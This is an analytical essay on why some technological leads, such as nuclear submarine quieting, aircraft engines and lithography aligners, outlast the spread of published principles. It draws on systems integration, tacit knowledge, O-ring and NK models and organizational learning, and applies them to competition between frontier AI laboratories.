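# Systems integration and organizational capability as sources of lasting technological leads

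## Technological leads and what a rival has to copy

A technological lead is the time during which one actor, usually a state or a company, can do something that no rival can. Many leads are short because competitors buy the product, take it apart, hire an engineer who worked on it, and soon build their own version. Some leads have lasted for decades, though, and surprisingly, several of the longest rest on published principles. Nuclear submarines are the standard example, along with aircraft carriers that launch and recover jets day and night, large rockets, and stealth fighters.

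Engineering undergraduates learn how a nuclear submarine's reactor works, including the equations. In the usual type, the pressurized-water reactor, uranium fuel heats water under so much pressure that it cannot boil. This water heats a second circuit, where steam forms and turns a turbine. Landing a jet on a carrier is even simpler on paper. A hook under the tail catches a steel cable, which must absorb the aircraft's kinetic energy within the length of deck available. For a 20-tonne jet that meets the cable at 70 metres a second and stops in 100 metres, the average force is about 490 kilonewtons, or two and a half times the jet's weight. Although this calculation is easy, very few navies can land jets on a moving ship night after night.

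Hyman Rickover, who ran the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, wrote the classic description of this gap. In *Paper Reactors, Real Reactors*, Rickover (1953) contrasted two kinds of reactor. The "academic" reactor is still a study. It is simple, small, cheap and light, and its designer expects to build it quickly from parts already on the market. The "practical" reactor is large, heavy, complicated and behind schedule, and it needs "an immense amount of development on apparently trivial items", corrosion above all. Rickover was defending his own kind of work, but the dates support him. The Naval Submarine League counts ten years and four months from the first controlled chain reaction, in Chicago in December 1942, to the day the Navy's prototype submarine reactor first sustained one. War work and secrecy account for part of that time (in 1946 knowledge about power reactors was scattered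 through classified files), but even the country that had the principle first took about ten years to turn it into a machine.

### Lead, lag and the choice of standard

A rival's replication lag is the time from the leader's first success to the rival's own success at a stated standard. The standard may be a *first working copy*, which works once; *performance parity*, where the rival's version does as well as the leader's; or *dependable operation*, where the rival succeeds routinely and in numbers. A lead lasts as long as the shortest lag among rivals, so its length is definite only for a stated standard.

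Estimates of how long a technological lead lasted can differ by decades, depending on what counts as matching it. The US Navy had *Nautilus*, the first nuclear submarine, at sea in 1955. According to *The Third Battle* (Cote 2003), a history of American anti-submarine warfare, Soviet nuclear submarines were deploying by the early 1960s, so the first working copy came within a few years. But those submarines were loud, and a submarine that its enemy can hear from far off has lost most of its value. The Soviet Union did not come close to or match American quietness until the Akula class of the mid-1980s, some thirty years after *Nautilus*, and the Akulas compared only with older American classes. They were also far quieter than the rest of the Soviet fleet, whose missile submarines stayed louder than its best attack submarines. Measured by quietness across the whole force, the Soviet Union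 had still not caught up when it fell.

Lags of this kind are hard to interpret. Between 80 and 90 percent of Soviet missile submarines lay in port in peacetime, which may reflect policy more than breakdowns. By Cote's account, the American navy kept only about 20 percent of its attack submarines forward at any time, and long-range missiles let Soviet crews threaten the United States from waters close to home. A follower can also improve every year and stay behind because the leader is improving too. Finally, a lag reflects willingness as well as ability. The Soviet navy had to persuade shipyards that answered to other ministries to bear the cost of quieting, and it often failed.

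### Cheap copying or scarce capability

One tradition in economics and political science implies that such lags should be rare. The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron studied how quickly nineteenth-century Germany overtook Britain and wrote in 1951 of a "penalty for taking the lead". In this view, latecomers learn from the pioneer's mistakes and adopt its innovations more cheaply than the pioneer made them. *Why We Should Worry About China's Relative Backwardness in Military Technology* (China-US Focus, 2017) applied this argument to weapons, saying that China could copy American hardware, save the cost of invention, and build faster and in larger quantities. It also acknowledged that backwardness is only an opportunity, which a country can fail to use.

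Theorists of international relations reached a similar view by studying competition between states. Kenneth Waltz argued that rivalry makes the major powers' weapons much alike, and Robert Gilpin argued that a dominant state's military techniques have historically tended to spread to other states. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, explain the reasoning behind this follower's-advantage view before arguing against it. On this view, an imitator avoids many of the research costs and the pioneer's errors, including whole projects that could never have worked, and can spend the savings on improving the design. Germany in the 1930s, for example, went from having no significant aircraft industry to being among the leaders in aviation in three years.

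Historians of technology and students of management have documented very advanced companies that failed to replicate an innovation even with the original blueprints and designs. Gilli and Gilli cite these cases against the view that imitation is easy. If copying were mainly a matter of getting the information, those companies should have succeeded. Gilli and Gilli also ask why any state would innovate instead of waiting if imitation is so easy. This objection is weaker, because even a lead of two or three years can be worth paying for, in war or in a market.

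Gilli and Gilli argue that imitation beats innovation only under two conditions: a follower must be able to acquire fairly easily the capabilities it needs to use foreign know-how, and that know-how must spread quickly. They say neither condition still holds because weapons have grown more complex, and they support this by comparing battleships before the First World War with today's stealth fighters. Other scholars dispute the claim, and Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues debated it in the same journal within the year, in *Military-Technological Imitation and Rising Powers* (2019). According to Gilli and Gilli, a follower lacks an ability that belongs to an organization, and describing that ability takes several terms.

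*Systems integration* is the work of making separately designed parts function together, including finding and removing faults that appear only in combination. For example, an oven, a kettle and a dishwasher may each pass their tests but blow a fuse when they all run at once. *Integration capability* is an organization's ability to do this work repeatedly and on schedule. When the Mare Island shipyard in California built its first Sturgeon-class submarine, USS *Gurnard*, the boat was surprisingly noisy, although engineers could find no particular flaw in the design. As Cote relates, they traced the noise to many minor imperfections in equipment that contractors had supplied and the yard had not checked well enough. The remedy was strict quality control at the yard and all its subcontractors. A rival that stole the drawings would have had a sound design but, without similar quality control,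 could well have built a noisy submarine.

*Tacit knowledge* is knowledge that people use but cannot fully write down. Gilli and Gilli quote the former US defense secretary Ashton Carter and his coauthors: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen." A recipe can tell a cook to knead dough until it is elastic, but a baker knows by touch when that is and struggles to explain it over the telephone. Factories rely on the same sort of judgment. In an example that Gilli and Gilli take from the management scholar Marco Iansiti, an employee with thirty years in manufacturing recognizes that one design detail will be easier to make than another but may be unable to say exactly why.

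*Absorptive capacity* is the stock of skills, facilities and prior knowledge that a rival needs before it can use what it learns from the leader. For example, a spy ring in the US Navy, run by John Walker, helped the Soviet Union learn how the Americans made submarine propellers, but, as Gilli and Gilli recount, Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough for the method.

The Soviet Union later obtained suitable machine tools from the Japanese firm Toshiba, and Cote credits the tools with making the quieter propellers possible. This example is therefore not clear proof that copying fails, because a follower can sometimes buy a missing part of its absorptive capacity. It is harder to say whether a follower can buy the rest, the thousands of small corrections like those on *Gurnard*.

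### The question for AI

A *transferable insight*, by contrast, is an idea or method that a competent rival can use once someone explains or demonstrates it. Much of the argument over who will lead in artificial intelligence depends on how much of the know-how for training the best models consists of such insights.

A frontier training run trains an AI model at or near the largest scale and highest capability of its time. The model is a mathematical function with an enormous number of adjustable values, its *weights*. In *pretraining*, the model predicts each next piece of a very large body of text, code and other data, and a program adjusts the weights to make the right continuation more probable. Thousands of specialized chips share the calculation for weeks or months. In *post-training*, the developer shapes the model with examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning, in which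 the model attempts tasks, a procedure scores the attempts, and a program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The result is a file of weights, so copying the file copies the model. *Compute* means the amount of calculation that goes into training or experiments, and also the hardware that supplies it.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, has given the best-known statement of the view that know-how is a set of separate items that can be listed. He said in March 2025 that many of the industry's algorithmic secrets are "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code", as Slashdot reported in *Anthropic CEO Says Spies Are After $100 Million AI Secrets*. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for the research organization RAND, that the valuable techniques are often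 compact and easy to pass on. They can leak through a conversation or a screen that a visitor happens to see, and a leak could wipe out an advantage that took years and billions of dollars to build.

According to the same study, better algorithms halved the compute that language models needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, a rival who received two years' worth of methods at once would gain as much as from eight times the compute. This is an upper bound on the gain from a leak, because the rate covers the whole field and developers published many of the improvements behind it. Any one company's private share must be smaller.

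Sun (2025), in *What does the man behind DeepSeek want*, quotes Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, as saying that any advantage a company gains by keeping its AI closed "will be short-lived". Liang says DeepSeek therefore embeds its value in its team, whose members accumulate know-how and build a culture of innovation. He agrees with Amodei that secrets get out, but holds that a company keeps something of value when they do. Both men had an interest in making these claims, since Amodei was asking the US government for help against industrial espionage, and Liang runs a company that gives its models away and needs a reason why rivals cannot simply overtake it.

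One leak or one departing employee can end a lead if the know-how is a list of insights, but not if it is an integration capability, because an employee takes along only one person's share of what the organization does. The propeller story suggests a position in between that seems especially relevant to rivals trying to copy a leader. A few lines of code may be very valuable to a laboratory that already trains at the frontier and almost worthless to one that does not.

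If a technological lead rests only on insights, rivals' lags should shorten soon after a method gets out, whether through publication, theft or a change of job. A new laboratory with money, chips and a few experienced people should match the leader's performance within months and operate reliably soon after, since it would have little left to learn. If the lead rests on scarce integration capability, publication should change much less. Newcomers would produce a first working copy early, then spend years on runs that stall, crash or fall short of the expected results. Those that did catch up would have hired whole teams or worked their way up through a series of smaller runs.

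How quickly a rival catches up is, on its own, poor evidence of how much it has learned. Amodei said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* that until DeepSeek, a Chinese firm, only three to five companies could produce frontier models, all of them American. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, attributed Chinese companies' ability to follow quickly to a mixture of real innovation by their own scientists, possible theft through hackers and insiders, and *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A company that distils has copied some of the leader's results but may have learned little about how to produce them.

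Hardware can also account for a lead, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of organizational capability. Liang named access to compute as the main gap between the United States and China in a leaked investor talk, which OODA Loop reported in *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng Breaks His Silence*. If he is right, a Chinese laboratory could know everything its American rivals know and still trail them. The most informative comparison would therefore be between two developers with similar compute and the same published methods, where one has completed runs at that scale before and the other is attempting its first.

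## Why many interacting parts make copying fail

USS *Gurnard* was noisy because of many minor imperfections, none of them serious alone. Small faults do so much damage in complex machines because their effects multiply. Suppose a product needs n tasks, all of which must succeed, and each succeeds with probability q, whatever happens in the others. The probability P that the whole product works is then

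P = qⁿ

With 100 tasks, the product works 37 percent of the time if q = 0.99 and 13 percent of the time if q = 0.98. A visitor would hardly notice the difference between a factory that gets one task in a hundred wrong and a factory that gets two wrong, yet the first makes nearly three times as many working products.

The relative gap grows with the number of tasks. With ten tasks the two factories succeed 90 and 82 percent of the time, a difference a customer might put down to luck. With 1,000 tasks both almost always fail, and a factory needs q = 0.999 to succeed even 37 percent of the time. An organization that is equally reliable at every task can therefore be good enough to make a simple product but not a complicated one.

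Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, built an economic theory on this multiplication. The name refers to the seals whose failure in cold weather destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*, a machine with thousands of other components. Kremer's production function is

E(y) = kᵅ · (q₁ · q₂ · … · qₙ) · n · B

Here E(y) is expected output and k is capital, such as machines and buildings. The exponent α, between 0 and 1, determines how much extra capital adds to output. There are n tasks, each done by one worker, and B is output per worker with one unit of capital if everyone performs perfectly. Each worker's q is the average share of the product's maximum value that remains after that worker does the task. A q of 0.95 can describe someone who does the job perfectly 95 percent of the time and otherwise ruins the product, or someone who always reduces its value by 5 percent.

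In this theory, a firm cannot make up for poor work by adding more of it. Two mediocre chefs, for example, cannot replace one good one. If q halves in two tasks, output falls by 75 percent, however well the other tasks are done. A firm with weak suppliers can try to make the missing input itself. McDonald's arranged its own beef production in Russia because it could neither import beef nor buy the quality it needed there. But Kremer points out that a firm that does this takes on more steps that can go wrong.

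The theory also implies that a rival will struggle to catch up by hiring, because a skilled worker adds more where everyone else's q is higher. Replacing one worker at 0.95 with one at 0.99 raises the chance of success by about 1.5 percentage points if the other 99 work at 0.99, but by only about 0.5 points if they work at 0.98. The leader can therefore afford to outbid the rival for the same engineer. In Kremer's model, however, workers bring only their own skill. An engineer who teaches new colleagues a better method could be worth far more to the rival than this calculation implies.

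Kremer cites a comparison of early twentieth-century cotton mills, which used the same equipment worldwide. One New England worker did as much as 2.3 workers in Germany, or nearly six in Greece, Japan, India or China, so buying the same machines was not enough to match New England's productivity. Multiplying faults may not have caused the difference, however, and Kremer acknowledges that each of the patterns that fit the theory could have other causes.

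The number of tasks, n, is also hard to measure. A waiter's job can count as one task with a q of 0.97 or as three tasks, each with a q of about 0.99. Giving the bolt to one worker and the nut to another raises the count but adds no new way to fail. So nobody can simply use the number of components or lines of software in a fighter as n.

### When one choice depends on another

The formula treats each task as right or wrong by itself. In design, a choice is often right only in combination with other choices, which creates a further problem for imitators. Management scholars study this problem with the *NK model*, which the biologist Stuart Kauffman introduced to describe evolution. A design consists of N yes-or-no decisions, so there are 2ᴺ possible designs. Each decision contributes to performance by an amount that depends on that decision and on K others. Performance is the average of the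 N contributions, which a computer draws at random. The model is convenient because researchers can make the search for a good design harder or easier by changing N and K, as *Influence of network topology on cooperative problem-solving systems* (2015) explains.

When K is zero, a designer can reach the best design by improving one decision at a time. With larger K, the designer can get stuck on a *local peak*, a design that any single change would make worse even though changing several decisions together would produce a better one. Suppose a rival's design scores 60 and the leader's, which differs in two decisions, scores 90, while the two hybrids score 30 and 40. If the rival tries the leader's two choices one at a time, each lowers its score. It may reasonably conclude that the leader's approach won't help, even though adopting both choices together would raise its score to 90.

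Local peaks multiply quickly as decisions become more interdependent. Twelve yes-or-no decisions allow 4,096 designs. *Exploring NK Fitness Landscapes Using Imitative Learning* (2015) examined a case in which each of twelve decisions depended on four others (N = 12, K = 4). That case had 53 peaks, and the paper found that large groups of searchers who copied their best member could stay stuck on a poor one indefinitely. According to *Predictability of the imitative learning trajectories* (2018), the average number of peaks is 2ᴺ/(N + 1) when every decision depends on every other, which gives about 315 for twelve decisions.

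Rivkin (2000), in *Imitation of complex strategies*, left the usual economic barriers to imitation out of the model to test whether complexity alone could deter copying. Imitators who improved their designs step by step got stuck with poor designs that no small change could improve. When imitators tried to copy the leader's whole strategy at once, small errors greatly reduced their performance. Even a rival that adopted many of the critical ingredients could end up with little of the leader's performance.

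Suppose an imitator copies each decision correctly with probability p. The copy preserves a decision's contribution only if that decision and the K others it depends on are all correct, which has probability p to the power K + 1. An imitator who gets 90 percent of decisions right keeps 90 percent of the leader's contributions when K is zero but only 59 percent when K is 4. If every decision depends on all the others, a single error replaces every contribution with a new random value, so a copy that is 99 percent correct performs about as well as a design picked at random.

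The leader faces a similar problem when it tries to repeat its own success, for example in a second factory. Rivkin's 2001 sequel, *Reproducing Knowledge*, compared an originator repeating its strategy with a rival imitating it, and found that the difference between them was greatest at moderate complexity. The following figures extend the simple calculation to an originator that gets 98 percent of decisions right and a rival that gets 90 percent right. They leave out later improvements by either side.

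| Other decisions each one depends on (K) | Contributions the originator keeps | Contributions the rival keeps | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 90% | 8 |
| 4 | 90% | 59% | 31 |
| 19 | 67% | 12% | 55 |
| 49 | 36% | under 1% | 36 |
| 199 | 2% | almost none | 2 |

The leader and its rival can both reproduce a simple strategy, but both fail to reproduce an extremely intricate one, so the leader's first success looks like a fluke. The leader's better information helps it most at moderate complexity. Its advantage depends on that information, so a rival that obtained it, perhaps by hiring the whole team, would close the gap at any level of complexity.

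Later work with the same kind of model makes imitation look less hopeless. *How Much to Copy?* (Csaszar and Siggelkow, 2010) found that copying can help a firm just by making it abandon its current practices, after which it may find something better by its own search. In *Revisiting the imitation assumption* (2018), imitators were more likely to catch up with the leader than firms that did not imitate, but also more likely to do far worse than if they had never tried. A lead ends when the first rival catches up, so even a small chance of success for each imitator can shorten it. If ten rivals each have an independent 10 percent chance, there is about a 65 percent chance that at least one will match the leader. Complexity should therefore protect a navy with one or two serious rivals better than a company with dozens.

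### Knowing the parts and knowing how they fit

Real designers know a good deal about which choices affect which, so they do not search at random, but much of this knowledge is hard to see from outside a firm, and sometimes from inside it. Henderson and Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*, distinguished *component knowledge*, about the parts and the ideas behind them, from *architectural knowledge*, about how the parts fit together and affect one another. In a room fan, component knowledge covers the motor and the blade, while architectural knowledge includes knowing that the best way to make the fan quieter may be to work on how the motor and housing interact.

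Once an industry has settled on a basic design, its firms organize themselves around that design and stop thinking much about how the parts fit together. At a fan maker, for example, the people who make the motor and the people who make the blade report to the same supervisor and meet every week. Their meeting reflects what the firm once learned about the two parts, even if no one there remembers it. One carmaker's methods for designing engine hoods had worked with the traditional steel, "although no one knew quite why". The firm discovered how little it understood those methods when it designed a hood in a new, lighter steel and the hood shook with the engine.

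Henderson and Clark tested their idea on the makers of photolithographic aligners, the machines that transfer circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. They gathered data on every development project from 1962 to 1986 and interviewed more than a hundred people. The industry went through four changes of architecture while its core technologies stayed largely the same. A newcomer took the lead each time, although the established firm had nearly always invested heavily in the new generation.

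One example is Kasper Instruments, which made contact aligners, in which a patterned mask touches the wafer. In the next generation, the proximity aligner, a small gap separates the two. The mechanism that sets the gap is therefore critical, and its accuracy depends on how it fits with the rest of the machine. Kasper used a slightly modified version of its old mechanism. When customers complained about accuracy, the firm blamed processing errors, which it believed had caused most of the trouble with its earlier machines. When Canon brought out a better aligner, a Kasper team examined it and said it was a copy of Kasper's. By 1986 Canon had made 67 percent of all sales of proximity aligners and Kasper had made 8 percent.

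Kasper's engineers were skilled, knew the components, and had Canon's aligner to study, yet they missed what made it good. A blueprint would probably have helped little, since they were judging the machine by the criteria for a contact aligner. Kasper did have other troubles, including frequent changes of top management and difficulty with high-volume manufacturing. Henderson and Clark also chose the industry partly because it offered several examples of the effect they were looking for, so their study cannot show how common the effect is.

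Their evidence also weakens the case for lasting leads. Architectural knowledge protected each leader only while the architecture stayed the same, and became a handicap once it changed. Newcomers had no old habits to unlearn and could organize themselves around the new design. An organization that is excellent at integrating today's system may therefore struggle when a rival arranges the parts differently.

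### Spares, modules and tests

The formula is weak as an account of engineering because it ignores designers' ability to keep a fault from ruining the product. They often fit two units where one would do. If each unit fails once in a hundred times, and the failures are independent, both fail only once in 10,000, and 100 such pairs all work 99 percent of the time. But if one failure in ten affects both units at once, all the pairs work only about 90 percent of the time. Each joint in *Challenger*'s boosters had two O-rings, for example, and cold weather stiffened both.

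Modular design helps by confining interactions within self-contained units. Suppose a factory divides its 100 tasks into ten modules of ten, checks each module, and rebuilds only those that fail. If the modules fit together without trouble, a factory with q = 0.99 performs about 111 tasks for each working product, and one with q = 0.98 performs about 122. Without modules, they would have to restart the whole product after each failure and would need about 273 and 754 tasks, respectively. The weaker factory gains far more, which suggests that modularity reduces a leader's work but also narrows its lead.

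Ethiraj, Levinthal and Roy (2008), in *The Dual Role of Modularity*, reached a similar conclusion by simulation. They kept the number of interactions constant and varied only where they occurred. Firms with fully modular designs improved quickly, but imitators eroded the leaders' advantage. When a few interactions crossed between modules, firms innovated almost as well and the leaders stayed ahead. IBM's System/360 computers may be a real example. Their modular architecture sped up development, but it also let other companies sell compatible equipment, and IBM's dominance in hardware began to decline at about the same time.

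Many products are hard to modularize fully, and somebody has to understand the connections that remain. *Cross-Border Innovation for Global Value Chain Orchestration* (Turkina, Van Assche and Mudambi, 2025) studied the aircraft-engine industry from 2002 to 2014. The five firms that led the supply chains had a wider technological scope, judged by their patents, than other firms, and their advantage grew as engines became more complex. Patents are a rough measure of what a firm knows, but the pattern is what one would expect if integrators have to understand parts they don't make themselves.

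The strongest objection to the formula is that factories can test their work. If tests catch 90 percent of faults and workers correct them, the chance q of completing a task correctly rises from 0.99 to 0.999, and all 100 tasks succeed 90 percent of the time. In the weaker factory, q rises from 0.98 to 0.998 and the success rate is 82 percent, so its threefold disadvantage almost disappears. If only the weaker factory tests, it succeeds 82 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for the stronger one. The ability to detect faults may therefore be scarcer and more valuable than the ability to avoid them.

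Faults that appear only when parts are combined are much harder to catch. A hundred parts form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and no organization tests them all. Engineers have to choose which to test, mostly from experience, and then interpret the results correctly. Kasper's customers had in effect tested its aligner and reported the fault, but the firm blamed the wrong cause. A fault that shows up only in the finished machine is also far more expensive than one caught earlier. Kremer describes production in which workers can catch a mistake before anyone wastes more effort on it, using the example of Rembrandt's assistants, who prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure before he added the face and hands.

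The multiplication therefore fits a rocket in flight very well, because nearly every part is essential and nobody can stop to make repairs. It fits much less well where faults cause only short delays, as when an AI training run resumes from a saved copy after a chip fails. It does not fit the search for new ideas at all. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*, a theory of economic development, contrasts production chains, where one weak link can sharply reduce output, with goods that can replace one another, where the most productive makers matter most. Research ideas are often like these replaceable goods. A laboratory that tries twenty independent ideas, each with a 10 percent chance of working, has an 88 percent chance that at least one will work, and it can discard the rest.

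Even where the formula fits, it explains the size of a gap better than its duration. The factory at q = 0.98 only has to halve its faults to match the leader. If it could do that in a year by reading a manual or hiring a consultant, the leader's threefold advantage would last only a year. For a lead to last decades, something must prevent the rival from improving that quickly.

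## Knowledge held by organizations, and why it takes time to build

A manual or a consultant can help a factory halve its faults only if somebody can write down or explain the remedy. Much of what a complex manufacturer knows can't be passed on this way. Hundreds of people each know a part of it, and the firm keeps it only by continuing to do the work.

### Routines, divided expertise and remembered faults

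Economists call the basic unit of an organization's knowledge a *routine*, a pattern of coordinated work that the organization repeats and that no single member knows in full. The standard account, *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (Nelson and Winter, 1982), treats routines as an organization's counterpart to a person's skills.

Suppose a shipyard has to find the source of an unexpected vibration. One engineer knows where to place the sensors, and another can interpret their readings. A purchasing clerk remembers that a supplier changed a bearing last spring, and a foreman knows whom to call first. None of them could find the fault alone, but they can find it together because each knows when to act and what to expect from the others.

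Some of an organization's routines preserve lessons that nobody there remembers learning. A shipyard may inspect a certain pipe joint twice because one leaked fifteen years ago, before any of its current inspectors arrived. A rival that copied the yard's procedures without knowing about the leak might well drop the second inspection to save time.

Becker, Lazaric, Nelson and Winter (2005), in *Applying organizational routines in understanding organizational change*, distinguish the part of a routine that is like a recipe, covering materials, machines and operations, from the way people divide, coordinate and manage the work. A firm can sell or lose the recipe fairly easily, but another firm that follows it may end up working quite differently. When French and German companies adopted the same international quality standard, for example, the French companies reproduced their existing lines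 of authority, while the German companies gave skilled workers more autonomy. A routine is also a kind of truce in which people have stopped fighting over who does what, and a new firm has to negotiate its own.

A team that leaves together takes much more of a working routine with it than its members would if they left separately. A group of ten contains 45 pairs of people who have learned to work together. One person who moves to a rival brings none of those pairs, five who move together bring ten, and the whole group brings all 45. This count is crude because some pairs matter far more than others, but a rival that hires a team of ten still gets much more of a working routine than one that hires ten people from ten different firms. This difference is also relevant to staff moves between AI laboratories. Even a complete team may depend on suppliers, test equipment and colleagues it has left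 behind.

### Why engine makers know more than they make

In *Knowledge specialization, organizational coupling, and the boundaries of the firm*, Brusoni, Prencipe and Pavitt (2001) studied aircraft engine control systems and concluded that the makers of such products need to know more than their own production requires. A firm can have a specialist manufacture a part, but it still has to understand the part well enough to fit it into the whole product.

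They gave two reasons: parts interact in ways that nobody predicted, and the technologies behind them improve at different speeds. *Managing Knowledge in Loosely Coupled Networks* (2001), a companion paper by Brusoni and Prencipe, illustrates uneven progress with the laptops of the time. Their processors had improved enormously, but their batteries could barely last a flight across the Atlantic. Somebody had to decide how much battery life to give up for more computing power, and a firm that understood only processors or only batteries would have decided badly.

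Engine controls changed in a similar way when digital electronics replaced hydraulic and mechanical devices. The new controls took over tasks from pilots and interacted with more of the engine. Prencipe (2004), in *Change, Coordination, and Capabilities*, studied the three companies that together held about 90 percent of the world market for large turbofan engines, using interviews and the companies' patents from 1977 to 1996. Prencipe disguised their names as A, B and C.

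Company C had always bought its controls from independent suppliers. Because it knew little about digital electronics, it was slower than its rivals to foresee the move to digital controls, and then had trouble fitting them into its engines. It caught up by investing in its own knowledge of the field and forming long-term partnerships with universities. It still bought the hardware, but wrote the core engine-control software itself. Its patents eventually covered the controls' functions, their physical form, and how their parts fitted together. C's recovery is evidence that a firm can catch up after a late start, although C had the advantage of already being one of the world's leading engine makers.

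An earlier study, *Breadth and Depth of Technological Capabilities in Complex Product Systems* (Prencipe, 2000), measured this knowledge in two ways. *Breadth* is the range of technologies a firm understands, and *depth* is how far that understanding extends from the overall design into the components. The engine makers widened their range when controls became digital. They also studied the insides of components, because they needed that depth to specify, assess and test what their suppliers delivered.

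The gearbox that drives an engine's accessories shows what can happen when a firm lets such knowledge lapse. Its technology had been stable for twenty years, and specialized suppliers designed and built it, so it seemed safe for engine makers to ignore. Then A and C launched much more powerful engines for the Boeing 777, and the larger size caused problems that neither they nor their suppliers could manage. In 1997 both companies had gearbox failures. In one case bearings seized for lack of lubrication, and two airlines had to ground aircraft. C's technical director told Prencipe that the company had kept outsourcing gearboxes and had lost the ability to integrate them.

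Company B, which had an in-house supplier and had continued to invest in gearbox technology, had no such trouble. A's engineers had shared offices with their supplier's team, so close contact was evidently not enough. With only three companies, the comparison cannot fully separate the effect of knowing about gearboxes from that of owning the supplier. But C later succeeded with digital controls without buying a supplier, which suggests that knowledge matters more than ownership.

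Like engine makers, system integrators across aeronautics need such wide knowledge, according to the patent study *Exploring the Miracle* (Acha, Brusoni and Prencipe). Hobday, Davies and Prencipe (2005), in *Systems integration*, go further, calling integration a core capability of the modern high-technology corporation. They trace it to military engineering practice in the 1940s and 1950s, and say many leading firms now compete by designing and integrating systems while managing networks of suppliers.

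### Why more money may not save much time

Dierickx and Cool (1989), in *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, argue that some of a firm's most important assets are not for sale, even to a rich rival. A firm can hire workers, but it has to develop their knowledge of its own products and methods internally. They compare know-how to the water in a bathtub. Research spending is the flow from the tap, and know-how that goes out of date leaks through a hole. A manager can increase research spending immediately, but know-how still takes time to accumulate.

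Dierickx and Cool use the term *time compression diseconomies* for the extra cost of building a given amount of know-how in a shorter time. A student doesn't learn as much in a one-year business degree as in a two-year one, even with twice the teaching per month. They cite earlier research which found that crash development programmes typically achieve less than programmes that spend the same money more slowly.

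Suppose that quadrupling annual spending only doubles annual learning, and that a rival spending $100 million a year would match the leader's current know-how in ten years.

| Time allowed | Spending per year | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | $100 million | $1 billion |
| 5 years | $400 million | $2 billion |
| 2 years | $2.5 billion | $5 billion |
| 1 year | $10 billion | $10 billion |

With these invented numbers, each halving of the time doubles the total cost. *The Timing of Resource Development and Sustainable Competitive Advantage*, a formal model of competing firms, derives the same kind of penalty for speed from diminishing returns to effort.

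On these assumptions, a government that badly wanted the technology could still buy its way to parity in a year. *Asset Stocks and Sustained Competitive Advantage*, a comment published alongside Dierickx and Cool's paper, treats slow accumulation as one more cost that a firm can weigh against the value of the result. Cycle time, a term used in an entry in the *Palgrave Encyclopedia of Strategic Management*, sets a firmer limit. If each prototype takes three years to build and test at sea, and reveals faults that the next must correct, a rival that needs four prototypes needs twelve years. Building all four at once would probably repeat the same mistakes in each. Money helps most when engineers can learn the lessons separately or replace a long trial with a quick and realistic test.

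The leader may also find further progress easier because it already knows so much. Dierickx and Cool add, however, that a rival can sometimes compete without building what the leader has built. Xerox had an extensive service network for its photocopiers, which would have taken a rival a long time to match. Canon designed copiers that needed less servicing, which made Xerox's network much less valuable.

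### When the leader cannot explain its success

Copying is harder still if nobody knows what to copy, a problem economists call *causal ambiguity*. A firm may have acquired its know-how partly by luck, and the firm itself may be unable to list everything that contributed. Dierickx and Cool credit Steven Lippman and Richard Rumelt with the related idea of "uncertain imitability", published in 1982. It implies that some firms can keep outperforming others even in a perfectly competitive industry.

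Suppose a yard that builds quiet submarines has forty unusual practices, of which ten reduce noise, and its managers don't know which ten. A spy who copies half the practices at random will get about five of the useful ones, and a manager who defects to a rival may sincerely recommend the wrong ones. The safest course for the rival is to copy all forty, even though thirty of them add expense without reducing noise.

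The same ignorance can hurt the leader, because a manager looking for savings does not know what is safe to cut. The engine makers' retreat from gearboxes seemed a sensible saving until the larger engines arrived. Ambiguity is a matter of degree, though. A firm that varies one practice at a time and measures the results will gradually learn which practices matter, and that knowledge can leak to rivals.

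### Learning and forgetting at Lockheed

The best measurements of how this kind of knowledge grows and fades come from aircraft factories. In 1936 the engineer T. P. Wright observed that the work needed to build an aircraft falls steadily as a factory builds more of them. Engineers came to expect a fall of about 20 percent each time the total number built doubled. This kind of rule, called a *learning curve*, implies that a factory never loses anything it has learned.

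In *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard (2000) tested that implication with records for the Lockheed L-1011 TriStar airliner, of which Lockheed built 250 between 1970 and 1984. At first, the labour needed per aircraft fell with experience, as usual. The 112th aircraft, built in the fifth year, took 226,000 hours of direct labour, about one-sixth as many as the first. The hours began to rise after demand slumped and output fell, and when orders recovered, each aircraft took more work than before.

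Benkard explained the rise by letting experience fade:

L = A · E⁻ᵇ

Eₜ = δ · Eₜ₋₁ + qₜ₋₁

L is the hours needed for one aircraft, E is the factory's experience, and A is a constant. The exponent b determines how quickly experience reduces the hours. Each month the factory keeps a share δ of its experience and adds q, the number of aircraft it completed the month before. Setting δ to 1 gives the ordinary learning curve. Benkard's best estimate was 0.96, which means about 61 percent of the experience a factory has at the start of a year remains at the end. The model fitted both the fall and the rise in hours per aircraft. A strike, changes in the rate of production and the difficulty of building several versions at once explained the data less well.

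Lockheed most likely lost knowledge because workers left or changed jobs. It laid workers off in the slump and often could not get the same ones back. Its union contract also let senior workers claim other jobs, so one vacancy could lead to as many as ten job changes, each putting someone into unfamiliar work. Benkard could not separate the effect of this turnover from ordinary forgetting by workers who repeated a task only once every few weeks. Either way, the finding supports Nelson and Winter's remark, which Benkard quotes, that organizations "remember a routine largely by exercising it".

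Experience was also partly specific to each model. In 1978 Lockheed began building a shorter version of the TriStar in the same plants. Only about 70 percent of the experience carried over, and the first of the new aircraft took roughly 25 percent more work than the old model would have.

At the rates Benkard estimated, a factory that stopped for two years would keep about 38 percent of its experience and need some 85 percent more hours per aircraft when it restarted. A leader therefore has to keep building to keep its position. Design teams can decay too. Britain, for example, lost much of its skill in designing submarines. Keeping such teams at work takes money and patient senior managers. *Dynamic Capabilities and Sustained Innovations* (Prencipe and Lazonick, 2005) traced four decades at the engine maker Rolls-Royce and found that innovation depended partly on who its senior managers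 were and how they gained control of funds.

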